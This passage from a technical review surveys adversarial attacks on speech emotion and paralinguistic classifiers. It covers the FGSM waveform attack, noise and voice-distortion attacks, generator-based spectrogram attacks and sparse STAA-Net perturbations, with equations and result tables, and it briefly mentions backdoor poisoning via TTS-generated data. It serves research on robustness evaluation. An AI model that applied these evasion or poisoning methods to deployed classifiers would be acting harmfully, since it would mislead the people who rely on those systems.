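where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\sigma$ a standard deviation and $\mu$ a mean. Ordinary correlation shows whether predictions rise and fall with the ratings. Concordance also requires them to have the right level and spread, and, as *Continuous Emotion Recognition via Deep Convolutional Autoencoder and Support Vector Regressor* (2020) points out, it penalises predictions that follow the ratings closely but at a constant distance.

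Suppose the correlation is 0.7, both standard deviations are 0.2 and the means are equal. The numerator is $2\times0.7\times0.2\times0.2=0.056$, the denominator is $0.04+0.04=0.08$, and the concordance coefficient is 0.70. If an attacker raises every prediction by 0.2, the correlation stays at 0.7 because the predictions rise and fall as before. The denominator gains $0.2^2=0.04$ and becomes 0.12, so concordance drops to 0.47. Reporting only the correlation would hide the attack's effect.

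Concordance also fails to distinguish some attacks. If the attacker raises a random half of the predictions by 0.2 and lowers the rest by 0.2, the means remain equal but the variance of the predictions doubles to 0.08. The denominator is again 0.12 and concordance is again 0.47, although correlation has now fallen to about 0.49. A uniform shift might make the system rate every caller as agitated, while a random one scrambles the order of a queue, but concordance is the same for both. *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness* (2023) points out that emotion models with equal correlation can behave very differently, and proposes a set of separate tests with pass marks.

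The coefficient is also calculated over a set of predictions, which is a problem for an attack on a single recording. *United we stand, Divided we fall* (2025), a study of emotion recognition from sound and video, trains its model to minimise 1 − CCC, as is common. An attacker would normally reuse this training loss. But with one recording and one score, the standard deviations are zero, so the coefficient is zero for any wrong prediction and its gradient can't guide the attack. The attacker has to use another loss, such as the squared error.

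Scores under attack should also be compared with ordinary performance, which is often low. For a model trained on podcast conversations, *EMO-Reasoning* (2025) reports concordance of 0.55 for arousal, 0.54 for dominance and 0.45 for valence. Even without an attack, that valence result is slightly worse than the attacked value in the example.

### What is the true label?

Anyone can check a transcript against the words in the recording, and a faint hiss doesn't change those words. The correct emotion label, by contrast, is a matter of judgement. EMOVO, an Italian corpus that Facchinetti and colleagues used, contains acted speech, yet the two groups of 24 listeners who validated it recognised the intended emotion only 80 percent of the time.

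Some of this disagreement may reflect the speech itself. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) suggests that certain utterances contain more than one emotion. Its model had an unweighted average recall above 0.75 for fewer than 10 percent of speakers when only its top answer counted, and for over 60 percent when either of its top two answers could be right. Part of that gain comes simply from allowing a second guess. Still, if a clip is plausibly both angry and disgusted, an attack that swaps the model's top two answers changes the label without clearly making it wrong.

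The same problem affects scores. If six raters score a clip's arousal between 0.4 and 0.7, an attacker who moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.65 leaves it within their range. A sensible margin $t$ would therefore exceed both the usual spread among raters and the model's usual error.

Altering a clip can also change the emotion people hear in it. Jaiswal and Mower Provost altered 900 clips from IEMOCAP in ten ways each, and three paid annotators compared every altered clip with its original and judged whether the emotional content was the same. Background sounds such as rain, coughing and ticking clocks rarely made a difference, even when loud, but changes to the voice did so more often. Raising the pitch altered the perceived activation in 22 percent of clips and lowering it did so in 29 percent, with smaller effects on valence. Changing the speed of the whole utterance altered perceived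 activation in 13 or 28 percent, depending on the setting. Higher pitch and faster speech usually sounded more activated.

These figures are approximate, because they come from a majority vote among annotators who agreed in 79 percent of cases, but they are large enough to matter. A transcription system should give the same words when someone speaks faster, but an emotion model that reports higher arousal may be right. A researcher who keeps the old label will still record a successful attack. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that their attack appeared more effective whenever it could use sounds that change what people perceive.

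### What a fair test needs

A fair test therefore needs people to judge the attacked recordings, and the result depends on what they are asked. In *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018), five adults listened to 200 attacked clips and tried to tell them from the originals. This tests whether listeners notice the attack, not whether they still hear the same emotion. They may hear a hiss and still hear anger. For scores, raters should place the original and the attacked clip on the same scale. If their average arousal rating rises by 0.15 and the model's output rises by 0.2, only the 0.05 difference is evidence of an attack in the strict sense.

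The test also needs a control with ordinary noise of equal strength, because noise alone can make emotion models perform worse. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's experiment, performance fell sharply when they added everyday background sounds, even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, although listeners generally heard the same emotion as before. An attack at 20 decibels that produces a similar fall may therefore be no more effective than background noise. Meng and colleagues' noise control had a success rate of zero, so noise alone doesn't explain the success of their attack on brain-signal models. Gong and Poellabauer played listeners clips with white noise at the same level as their perturbation, but they don't report how their classifiers performed on those clips.

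For the fast gradient sign method, a matched noise control is easy to make. The attack changes every sample by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down, so a researcher can keep the size of each change and choose the signs by coin toss. The noise then has the same maximum, power and signal-to-noise ratio as the attack, so any error the attack causes beyond that of the noise comes from its choice of signs.

Finally, resistance to an attack counts as robustness only if the model can do the task. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight language models that take speech as direct input. Seven behaved much the same when a speaker sounded frustrated, but they had not detected the frustration in the voice, so the study does not count this as robustness. The eighth did change its behaviour, although it had not detected the frustration either. In the extreme case, no perturbation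 can change the output of a regressor that answers 0.5 for every clip, but its concordance with the raters is zero.

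## How did the first attack on paralinguistic classifiers work?

Gong and Poellabauer applied the fast gradient sign method, already used on images, to the samples of a speech recording. The attack can be written in one line of mathematics. Most of the work was deciding what to perturb and finding a network whose gradients reached the whole recording.

### Why change the waveform?

Some earlier attacks had altered a recording's features and then turned the features back into sound. Gong and Poellabauer take as their main comparison a 2017 attack by Iter, Huang and Jermann, who extracted MFCCs from speech, perturbed them and rebuilt a recording from the result. Many different waveforms have the same MFCCs, so the rebuilding software has to fill in the missing detail, and the new clip would differ from the original even if the attacker had changed nothing. The listener hears both changes together:

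$$\eta_{\text{overall}}=\eta_{\text{conversion loss}}+\eta_{\text{adversarial}}$$

Rebuilding the audio can distort it more than the adversarial change does. According to Gong and Poellabauer, people could still understand the speech that Iter and colleagues rebuilt, but it sounded very different from the originals.

The 2015 attack on music classifiers perturbed spectrograms, which keep more of the signal than MFCCs. But the frames of a spectrogram overlap, so each audio sample contributes to more than one frame. If an attacker edits neighbouring frames independently, usually no waveform will match the edited values exactly, so the rebuilt sound again only approximates them.

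Measuring the size of a change is also a problem, because the attacker wants the smallest change that works, and a small change to the features can be a large change to the sound. MFCCs use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Raising that logarithm by 0.7 doubles the energy, which multiplies the amplitude by about 1.4. In a band where the speech has an amplitude of 0.1, the attacker has to add about 0.04, but in a band with an amplitude of 0.001, about 0.0004 is enough. The two changes are the same size in the features, but the amplitudes added to the sound differ by a factor of 100.

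Gong and Poellabauer therefore attacked networks that take in raw samples, which was a sensible way to avoid rebuilding audio from features. Two months later, Carlini and Wagner used another way. They also perturbed the waveform, but their target, DeepSpeech, computes MFCCs before running its neural network, so they calculated the gradient through the MFCC stage and back to the samples. A waveform attack can also work on a system that uses hand-designed features, as long as the attacker can differentiate the steps that produce them.

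The claim that the new perturbation is "much smaller" than a feature-level one is weakly supported. Gong and Poellabauer compared by eye the spectrogram of one of their examples with a figure in the earlier paper, and the two attacks had different targets.

### How small changes add up

Their explanation of why the attack should work, which they call the accumulation effect, is the argument about a single neuron that reads all $n$ samples of a waveform. It comes almost unchanged from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. With $w$ for the neuron's weights, the perturbation adds $w\cdot\eta$ to the ordinary activation $w\cdot x$. The attacker gives each change the sign of its weight, so every product $w_i\eta_i$ is positive. With $m$ for the average magnitude of the weights, the total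 is

$$w\cdot\eta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon m n.$$

Gong and Poellabauer used six-second clips at 16,000 samples per second, so $n$ is 96,000. Suppose $m$ is 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. Changing one sample then shifts the activation by only 0.00002, but changing all of them shifts it by 1.92. If the signs of the changes were random, the typical shift would be $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, or about 0.006.

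Suppose the neuron is the whole classifier, and a logistic function turns its activation into the probability that a speaker is angry. An activation of −1 gives 27 percent. The aligned perturbation adds 1.92, raising the activation to 0.92 and the probability to 72 percent, so the label changes to angry. Random changes of the same size leave the probability at 27 percent.

In the networks that Gong and Poellabauer attacked, each first-layer neuron reads 40 samples, or 2.5 milliseconds of sound. At that length, the aligned perturbation has only about six times the effect of a random one ($\sqrt{40}$), compared with about 310 times for the imaginary neuron. Later layers combine the results over longer stretches, so the effect may build up, but only if the small shifts reinforce one another from layer to layer. Each layer also contains 32 different filters, so one perturbation can't line up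 perfectly with all of them.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out another weakness in the argument. If the weights and inputs keep the same distribution, the ordinary activation $w\cdot x$ also grows in proportion to $n$, so the perturbation does not grow relative to the signal. They tested this with a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels multiplied the number of inputs by 51, but the average change per pixel needed to misclassify 99 percent of the digits stayed about the same.

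Gong and Poellabauer count high sampling rates as part of the danger because thirty seconds of sound at 44,100 samples per second has more than a million dimensions. By Tanay and Griffin's reasoning, however, recording the same speech at a higher rate needn't make a classifier easier to fool. Their objection doesn't affect the comparison between aligned and random perturbations, which is the more useful half of the argument.

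Researchers dispute whether deep networks are linear enough to justify the fast gradient sign method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found more non-linearity in the direction of the gradient's signs than in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner saw something similar in DeepSpeech. When they moved a recording in the fast gradient sign direction, the loss for their target phrase at first fell faster than it did on the path toward a known adversarial example, but it soon stopped falling, and a single step never produced the phrase. They attributed this to the MFCC calculation and the depth of the recurrent network. They could still use a single step for untargeted attacks, the only kind Gong and Poellabauer attempted.

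### Gradients that fade towards the start of the clip

The attack targeted WaveRNN, Gong and Poellabauer's name for a network that Trigeorgis and colleagues published in 2016. By 2017 it was a standard baseline in the field's annual competition. The network cuts a recording into 40-millisecond frames and runs each frame through eight convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the samples. After each convolutional layer, a pooling layer keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length. A recurrent layer then processes the frames in order, updating an internal state with each one, and the final state determines the label.

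Gong and Poellabauer found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input was near zero almost everywhere except at the end of the clip. In the example they plot, it was near zero for the first 60,000 of 96,000 samples, or nearly four of the six seconds. They say the fast gradient sign method would therefore perturb only the last part of the recording.

They explain this with the simplest recurrent network, whose state after frame $t$ is $s_t=\tanh(Ux_t+Ws_{t-1})$, where $U$ and $W$ are matrices of weights. There is one label $\hat y$ for the whole clip, and the network computes it from the last state, $s_N$. To reach an early frame $x_i$, the gradient has to travel back from the last state through every state in between:

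$$\nabla_{x_i}J=B_i\,D_i\,D_{i+1}\cdots D_{N-1}\,\nabla_{s_N}J$$

Here the matrix $D_j$ carries the gradient back from state $s_{j+1}$ to state $s_j$, and $B_i$ carries it from state $s_i$ to frame $i$. A six-second clip has 150 frames, so the gradient for the first frame includes 149 factors $D_j$. If each factor shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a millionth of it remains at the first frame, compared with about 35 percent at a frame ten steps from the end.

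The published proof is incomplete. Gong and Poellabauer argue that every factor has a size between 0 and 1 because the slope of tanh does, so the product must go to zero. But each factor also contains the matrix $W$, and even a product of numbers no greater than 1 need not approach zero. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), which analyses the same effect in training, shows that with tanh the gradient is guaranteed to vanish when the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is below 1. With a larger eigenvalue, the gradient can grow.

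So the fading is common in recurrent networks but not mathematically necessary. Gong and Poellabauer observed it in a trained model even though the model had long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a type of recurrent layer built to retain information for longer.

One step in the paper's account remains puzzling. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient changes a sample as much as a large one. The early samples would go unperturbed only if their gradients were exactly zero, which can happen when numbers become too small for the computer to store. If the gradient halved at every frame, it would reach zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic after roughly 126 to 149 frames. If it shrank too little to reach zero, the method would still perturb the whole clip, but the early changes would have hardly any effect on the output, at least as long as the gradient accurately predicted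 their effect. The attacker would therefore do badly in either case.

Padding may have made things worse. The average IEMOCAP utterance lasts 4.46 seconds, and Gong and Poellabauer padded shorter clips with zeros to six seconds. They don't say where they put the zeros. If the zeros came after the speech, as is usual, about two thirds of the stretch with usable gradients in an average clip would have been silence.

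To solve this, they computed the attack on a different network, WaveCNN. It starts with the same eight convolutional layers, then joins the outputs of all the frames and passes them through six more convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and a conventional final stage. An early frame is therefore as few steps from the output as a late one, and the gradient plot for this network has usable values across the whole clip. They then used the recordings made against WaveCNN to attack WaveRNN, relying on transferability.

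Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech without a substitute model, although it also contains recurrent LSTM layers. This probably worked because a transcription network produces an output for every frame, so part of the loss arises close to each moment of the recording and the gradient has only a short way to travel. Fading input gradients are a particular problem for networks that give one answer at the end, and this is one of the few reasons a paralinguistic label is *harder* to attack than a transcript.

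Useless gradients don't make a network safe from attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, random, or too small or large to use. Attackers could get around such defences. Gong and Poellabauer had already found a way around unusable gradients in a network where they weren't a deliberate defence.

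### Three tasks from one corpus

They trained both networks separately on three tasks from the audio of IEMOCAP:

- **Sex:** male or female, with all 10,039 utterances.
- **Emotion:** angry or sad, with 1,103 and 1,084 utterances.
- **Identity:** which of four people, two men and two women, was speaking, with 3,630 utterances.

The data was split into 75 percent for training, 5 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing, and all samples were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without an attack, the two networks, WaveRNN and WaveCNN, both recognised the speaker's sex with 88 percent accuracy. Their respective accuracies were 84 and 85 percent on emotion, and 69 and 73 percent on identity.

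The table shows the share of test clips each network mislabelled before and after the attack, at the perturbation budget Gong and Poellabauer quote for each task.

| Task | Budget $\epsilon$ | WaveRNN | WaveCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
| Identity | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

The 29 percent for WaveCNN on identity doesn't match its stated accuracy of 73 percent, which implies 27 percent, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

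These losses are large, but many answers were still correct after the attack. At a budget of 0.02, WaveRNN still classified the sex of 69 percent of the speakers correctly, while its error on emotion reached 51 percent.

The tasks were easier than real ones. Angry and sad speech differ in loudness and in how much the pitch varies, whereas most emotion systems have to separate at least four classes. Gong and Poellabauer simplified the tasks on purpose, because attacking a model that already performs badly proves little, and because plain accuracy is a fair measure when classes are similar in size.

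The paper doesn't mention keeping the speakers in the training and test sets separate. With ten speakers in the corpus and a random split of the utterances, every speaker in the test set would also have been in the training set. This overlap is unavoidable when the task is to identify which of four known speakers is talking. For sex and emotion recognition, it probably inflates the accuracy before the attack, since the network can learn the ten individual voices. It could raise or lower the accuracy under attack, and the experiment doesn't show which.

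### How loud was the perturbation?

The abstract says that the attack impairs audio quality "only minimally". The budgets suggest otherwise. When samples run from 0 to 1, silence presumably sits at 0.5, and no sample can be further than 0.5 from it. Speech is mostly much quieter than its peaks, so 0.05 is a reasonable guess at its root-mean-square level. The fast gradient sign method moves practically every sample by the full $\epsilon$, so the perturbation's level is 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

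$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.02}\approx 8\ \text{decibels}.$$

The added noise has 40 percent of the amplitude of the speech, which anyone would hear. On the same assumption about the speech level, the speech-to-noise ratio is about 10 decibels for the quoted emotion result and 4 decibels for identity. If the speech had twice the assumed amplitude, each ratio would rise by 6 decibels, and the noise would still be easy to hear.

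The true ratio could also be lower. Gong and Poellabauer write that they performed the attack "twice in all tests". If they mean two full steps in succession, a sample could move by 0.04, and the ratio could drop to 2 decibels.

How quiet the attack seems depends heavily on the measure. Carlini and Wagner report a mean distortion of −31 decibels for their attack, comparing the perturbation's peak with the speech's peak. By that measure, a budget of 0.02 against speech that peaks at 0.5 comes to −28 decibels, which makes the two attacks look almost equally quiet. But comparing peaks is a poor guide to the loudness of a perturbation that stays at its peak throughout.

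Gong and Poellabauer describe the perturbation as sounding like "normal" noise on top of an unchanged voice, and they don't claim that listeners will miss it. The 2017 version of the paper says that people have no trouble recognising the emotion. The later version adds a listening test with ten people, who also heard clips with white noise at the same level. The panel is small, but the comparison is a good way to judge whether the perturbation disturbs people more than an equally loud hiss. The perturbation is still audible, which doesn't disqualify it as an adversarial example, but a recording with this much noise gives a listener a reason to be suspicious.

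### Was it more than noise?

The perturbation is so loud that the lack of white-noise results for the classifiers is a serious gap. Jaiswal and Mower Provost's emotion models did much worse with background sounds at 20 decibels, which is far fainter than this perturbation. Some of the errors in the table would therefore probably have occurred with any noise of the same strength, but without a white-noise control, we can't tell how many.

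An attack normally does the most damage to the network it was computed on. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) tested single-step attacks on five image networks and found this pattern in all five. One network mislabelled 70.5 percent of the examples made against itself and between 23 and 37 percent of those made against the others. The attack on paralinguistic classifiers had the opposite result, as WaveRNN, which the attacker never used to compute anything, did worse than WaveCNN on all three tasks.

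As the perturbation budget grew, WaveCNN's error rose steadily, while WaveRNN's barely changed until the perturbation passed a certain level and then climbed steeply. WaveRNN's error also fluctuated on the sex task, which Gong and Poellabauer attribute to chance in the behavior of the loss. They attribute the attack's transfer to the shared design of the networks' front layers, which may have led both networks to learn similar filters.

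That may be right, but a threshold would also appear if the network coped with faint noise and failed in loud noise. The gradient seems to have mattered against WaveCNN, where even small perturbations had an effect, and much of WaveRNN's drop in performance seems to have come from noise. This is an inference from the shape of two curves, and a single run with random signs could overturn it.

The attack lowered WaveRNN's accuracy on emotion to about chance, but it did not reliably push the output towards the wrong answer. The error rates of 48 and 51 percent were effectively the same as guessing, given that the test set held only about 440 clips. Gong and Poellabauer call 50 percent the upper bound on the error rate with two classes and 75 percent the bound with four, but these are only the chance rates, and a deliberate attack can go well beyond them. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same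 one-step method to raise the error of a linear classifier that separates the digits 3 and 7 from 1.6 to 99 percent.

Gong and Poellabauer showed that someone without access to a paralinguistic network's parameters can make it fail on speech that people still understand, by adding a signal computed on a similar network trained on the same data. They also found a practical way to compute gradients for classifiers that give one answer per recording. Their results don't demonstrate an attack that is quiet, targeted, or clearly more effective than ordinary noise. Researchers working on emotion took up the problem the following year.

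## How have attacks on speech emotion recognition developed since 2018?

Since 2018, researchers have attacked trained emotion classifiers by altering the waveform, the spectrogram, or the features that a self-supervised encoder produces. An altered waveform can be played as audio, but an altered spectrogram or feature vector may not correspond to any possible sound, so success with those is weaker evidence that a caller could fool the system. Other researchers have poisoned the training data instead, as in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026).

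### Noise and voice distortion

The simplest attack uses no information about the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, Latif, Rana and Qadir added recordings of a café, a meeting and a station to speech. They estimated how much noise each clip already contained, gave the new noise $\delta$ the same mean and variance, and multiplied it by a factor $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 2:

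$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\delta$$

A factor of 1 doubles the power of the clip's background noise, an increase of 3 decibels. A factor of 2 adds four times the original noise power, so the total is five times the original, an increase of 7 decibels.

Latif and colleagues attacked a network with two LSTM layers that used hand-designed features to classify emotions in speech as positive or negative. They tested it on IEMOCAP and on FAU-AIBO, a corpus of German children talking to a robot dog, with different speakers in the training and test data. At a factor of 2, the error rate rose from 31.65 to 56.87 percent on FAU-AIBO and from 43.59 to 66.87 percent on IEMOCAP.

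Facchinetti and colleagues repeat the two figures measured under attack but leave out the ones measured without it, which makes the attack look stronger than it was. Even before the attack, the IEMOCAP model was only about six points better than guessing. The original figures are also uncertain, because one table in the 2018 paper gives a maximum error of 53.57 percent for station noise on FAU-AIBO and another gives 66.87 percent for what appears to be the same condition.

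Five listeners could not distinguish 96 percent of the attacked IEMOCAP clips, or 91 percent of the attacked FAU-AIBO clips, from the originals. But the clips had different noise factors, so these percentages don't show how noticeable the noise was at a factor of 2, the level at which the attack did the reported damage.

Latif and colleagues call their method the first black-box attack on speech emotion recognition, although Gong and Poellabauer had already fooled WaveRNN without using its parameters. Latif and colleagues' method is also closer to a test of robustness to noise, because it doesn't search for a sound that worsens the model's performance.

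Gao, Yan and Dong (2022), in *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*, borrowed three transformations that engineers use to disguise voices. One warps the frequency axis, as if the speaker had a longer or shorter vocal tract. Another smooths out rapid fluctuations in the energy at each frequency. The third, the McAdams transformation, shifts the resonances of the vocal tract. It treats each resonance as an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$, where $\pi$ stands for the highest frequency in the recording, and raises the angle to a power:

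$$\theta'=\theta^{\alpha}$$

At 16,000 samples per second, a coefficient $\alpha$ of 0.8 moves a resonance from 1,000 to about 1,200 hertz, and a coefficient of 1 changes nothing.

The attacks targeted three networks that recognised four emotions in the IEMOCAP dataset with 64 to 78 percent accuracy. The McAdams transformation with a coefficient of 0.8 lowered accuracy to between 8.7 and 10.5 percent. At the settings Gao and colleagues preferred, warping the frequency axis lowered it to about 11 percent, and smoothing lowered it to between 13 and 15 percent.

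They judged the quality of the altered speech by how accurately an automatic system transcribed it. The word error rate rose by 6 points with the McAdams transformation and by 10 points with frequency warping, from 11 to 21 percent. This suggests that most of the words were still recognizable, but word error rate doesn't measure whether people still heard the same emotion. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's study, changes to the voice sometimes altered the emotion people heard.

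A coefficient of 1.05 moves a resonance at 1,000 hertz only to about 954 hertz, a smaller shift than the ordinary difference between many speakers. Yet the accuracy of one network, CNN-MAA, fell surprisingly far, from 76 to 19 percent, even though Gao and colleagues describe its training method as including artificial changes in vocal tract length.

Both studies also report results below chance. An attack that isn't computed against a model has no obvious way to steer that model away from the right answer. A fixed distortion could do so if it made each emotion resemble another, for instance by making sad speech sound neutral and neutral speech sound angry. But raising the resonances had almost the same effect on accuracy as lowering them, which makes that explanation less likely. Both experiments need repeating before anyone relies on their exact figures.

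### Training a network to alter spectrograms

Other researchers used the model's gradients but applied the changes to spectrograms. In an early example from 2020, described by Facchinetti and colleagues, Zhao Ren and co-workers used the fast gradient sign method on DEMoS, an Italian corpus. As the permitted changes grew larger, the unweighted average recall of three networks fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

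The fast gradient sign method needs a new gradient for every clip. Ren, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*, instead trained a second network, a generator, that takes in a spectrogram and outputs a perturbation. The generator's loss balances fooling the target against staying close to the original:

$$L=\alpha\max\big(f_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x'),\,0\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}(x',x)$$

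Here $f_k$ is the target's probability for emotion $k$, $y$ is the correct emotion, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the altered and original spectrograms. The first term reaches zero once another emotion is at least as likely as the correct one. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.02.

A generator that has learned to fool one network may do poorly against another, and if the attacker retrains it on the second network, it may forget the first. Lifelong learning is a family of methods for training on tasks in sequence without this loss. Ren and colleagues used a version called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for the earlier target:

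$$L_{\text{lifelong}}=L+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here, $\theta_i$ is a parameter of the generator, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after training on the earlier target, $F_i$ estimates the parameter's importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator trained for 10,000 steps on the first target and for only 1,000 on each new one.

DEMoS contains 9,365 non-neutral clips from 68 speakers. The researchers induced emotions in the speakers rather than asking them to act. The clips cover seven emotions, so guessing gives a recall of about 14 percent. The table shows the unweighted average recall of the three target networks on attacked test clips, where lower values mean a stronger attack. The means are calculated from the published figures.

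| How the generator was trained | CNN-4 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On CNN-4 only | 21.9% | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.8% |
| On all three together | 28.0% | 18.5% | 23.9% | 23.5% |
| On each in turn, no penalty | 41.4% | 28.8% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| On each in turn, lifelong learning | 38.5% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 32.8% |

Lifelong learning helped the generator stay effective against the two earlier targets, but only by about 3 points each, and made it much less effective against the last one. On average, its attacks were weaker than those from retraining without a penalty. They were also weaker when the targets came in the reverse order, with means of 31.4 and 28.4 percent. Ren and colleagues conclude that lifelong learning was better in the order shown. This is true of the average over their development data, which they also used to choose $\lambda$, but not of the average over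 the test data.

The rows for all three targets measure performance against networks that the generator had trained on. In a stricter test of transferability, against the unseen ResNet-50, the generator lowered recall to 46.9 percent after lifelong learning on CNN-4 and VGG-16, compared with 54.5 percent for the generator trained on CNN-4 alone. In the reverse direction, with CNN-4 as the unseen target, the gain was only about 2 points.

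The researchers call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know the targets' parameters. But training a generator with this loss by ordinary gradient descent requires those parameters, because the gradients have to pass through the target. The term fits only the finished generator, or its use against a network that was not used to train it.

### Seven attacks on one architecture

Facchinetti and colleagues made the broadest comparison of existing attacks. They trained separate models on German (EmoDB), Italian (EMOVO) and English (RAVDESS) speech, all with the same design of convolutional layers followed by an LSTM layer. Each input was a spectrogram of three seconds of sound, with 128 frequency bands and 261 frames, or 33,408 cells. Without an attack, accuracy was 0.909 for German, 0.872 for Italian and 0.911 for English.

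These accuracies are probably inflated. The researchers made eight extra versions of every recording by changing its speed or pitch before splitting the data into training and test sets. Versions of one recording could therefore appear in both sets, as could recordings by the same speaker. They also reduced each corpus to five emotions and removed anger from all three, partly to balance the classes. The results therefore don't cover anger, the emotion that call centres most want to detect.

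All seven attacks were untargeted, and five were white-box. Three of the white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, work on the cells of a spectrogram much as they do on other inputs. The fourth, DeepFool, treats the boundary between two emotions as flat and steps to the nearest point on it. If $s(x)$ is the difference between the two emotions' scores, the step is $-s(x)\,\nabla s/\lVert\nabla s\rVert_2^2$, and the program repeats it until the label changes. The fifth, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, ranks cells by how much changing them would raise the score of a wrong emotion and lower that of the original one. It changes the top-ranked cells by a set amount, then recalculates the ranking.

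The two black-box attacks were the boundary attack and the pixel attack. The pixel attack changed up to ten cells and improved its choices by trial and selection.

The next table gives the accuracy under the most damaging setting of each attack. Guessing would give about 20 percent. The last column gives the average change per spectrogram cell across the corpora. Because the researchers standardised the spectrograms, a change of 1 is about one standard deviation.

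| Attack | German | Italian | English | Average change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.20–1.07 |
| Basic iterative | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 0.15–0.16 |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.1–1.9 |
| Saliency map | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.002–0.003 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.03–0.05 |
| Pixel | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 0.0006–0.0009 |
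| Boundary | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% | 0.76–1.31 (German and English) |

The white-box attacks pushed accuracy well below chance, so they did more than make the speech unrecognisable. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to their strength. DeepFool is designed to find small changes, and on images it needs smaller ones than the fast gradient sign method, yet here it moved the average cell by more than a standard deviation. Its settings or implementation may have been at fault. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy to the same level at every perturbation budget the researchers tried, so the experiment doesn't show how small a budget would have been enough.

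The saliency map attack is the most striking result, because an attacker who knows the model can apparently make it fail almost every time by changing about 0.3 percent of the spectrogram or less. This estimate assumes that each altered cell moved once by the full unit the researchers allowed, in which case the average change corresponds to roughly 70 to 100 of the 33,408 cells.

Differences between languages were tiny under the five white-box attacks, which left an average accuracy of between 6.3 and 6.8 percent on all three corpora. Facchinetti and colleagues still suggest that English may be the most vulnerable and Italian the most resistant, but the boundary attack left the English model with by far the highest accuracy. The corpora also differ in the number of actors, the sentences, the emotions kept and the amount of data, so even a large gap in accuracy could not have been attributed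 to language.

The difference between male and female speech was just as slight. After white-box attacks, accuracy was lower on male voices in 9 of 15 comparisons. If sex made no difference, that many or more would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. Most gaps were between 1 and 4 percentage points. Only the pixel attack produced large gaps. It left accuracy at 42 percent for English-speaking women and 23 percent for English-speaking men, but on the Italian corpus it reduced accuracy slightly more for female voices.

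### Sparse changes to sound and features

A sparse attack changes only a few of the input's values. The result on spectrograms suggests that such attacks can be effective, but choosing the best positions is difficult because the number of possible combinations is enormous. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *STAA-Net*, trained a generator to choose the positions and the changes in a single pass over the waveform. It produces two lists as long as the recording:

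$$\eta=v\odot m,\qquad |v_i|\le\epsilon,\qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}$$

The list $v$ contains the size of each change, and the mask $m$ determines which changes happen. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists position by position. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones leaves no useful gradient, so during training the program rounds only half the time, at random. The loss rewards wrong labels and penalises large changes, a mask with many ones, and mask values far from zero or one before rounding.

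The researchers trained generators against Emo18, a small convolutional and LSTM network with 1.3 million parameters, and a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 90 million. They tried the resulting attacks on two other models, Zhao19, which resembles Emo18, and WavLM, which resembles wav2vec 2.0. The budget $\epsilon$ was 0.05 on DEMoS and 0.01 on IEMOCAP. For comparison, they ran projected gradient descent on a limited number of samples.

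In the table of test results, "Samples changed" is an average over successful attacks, and the last four columns show attack success rates. These rates don't seem to count clips that the model already mislabelled, because a one-sample attack scored almost zero throughout, even on models that mislabelled nearly half of the clean clips.

| Corpus, model attacked in training | Method | Samples changed | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
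|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMoS, Emo18 | Gradient descent | 9.9% | 67.8% | 52.7% | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| DEMoS, Emo18 | STAA-Net | 6.3% | 78.5% | 53.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% |
| DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 | Gradient descent | 23.1% | 74.2% | 65.1% | 99.1% | 33.6% |
| DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 12.9% | 78.1% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 52.1% |
| IEMOCAP, Emo18 | Gradient descent | 29.2% | 80.3% | 61.3% | 41.1% | 40.4% |
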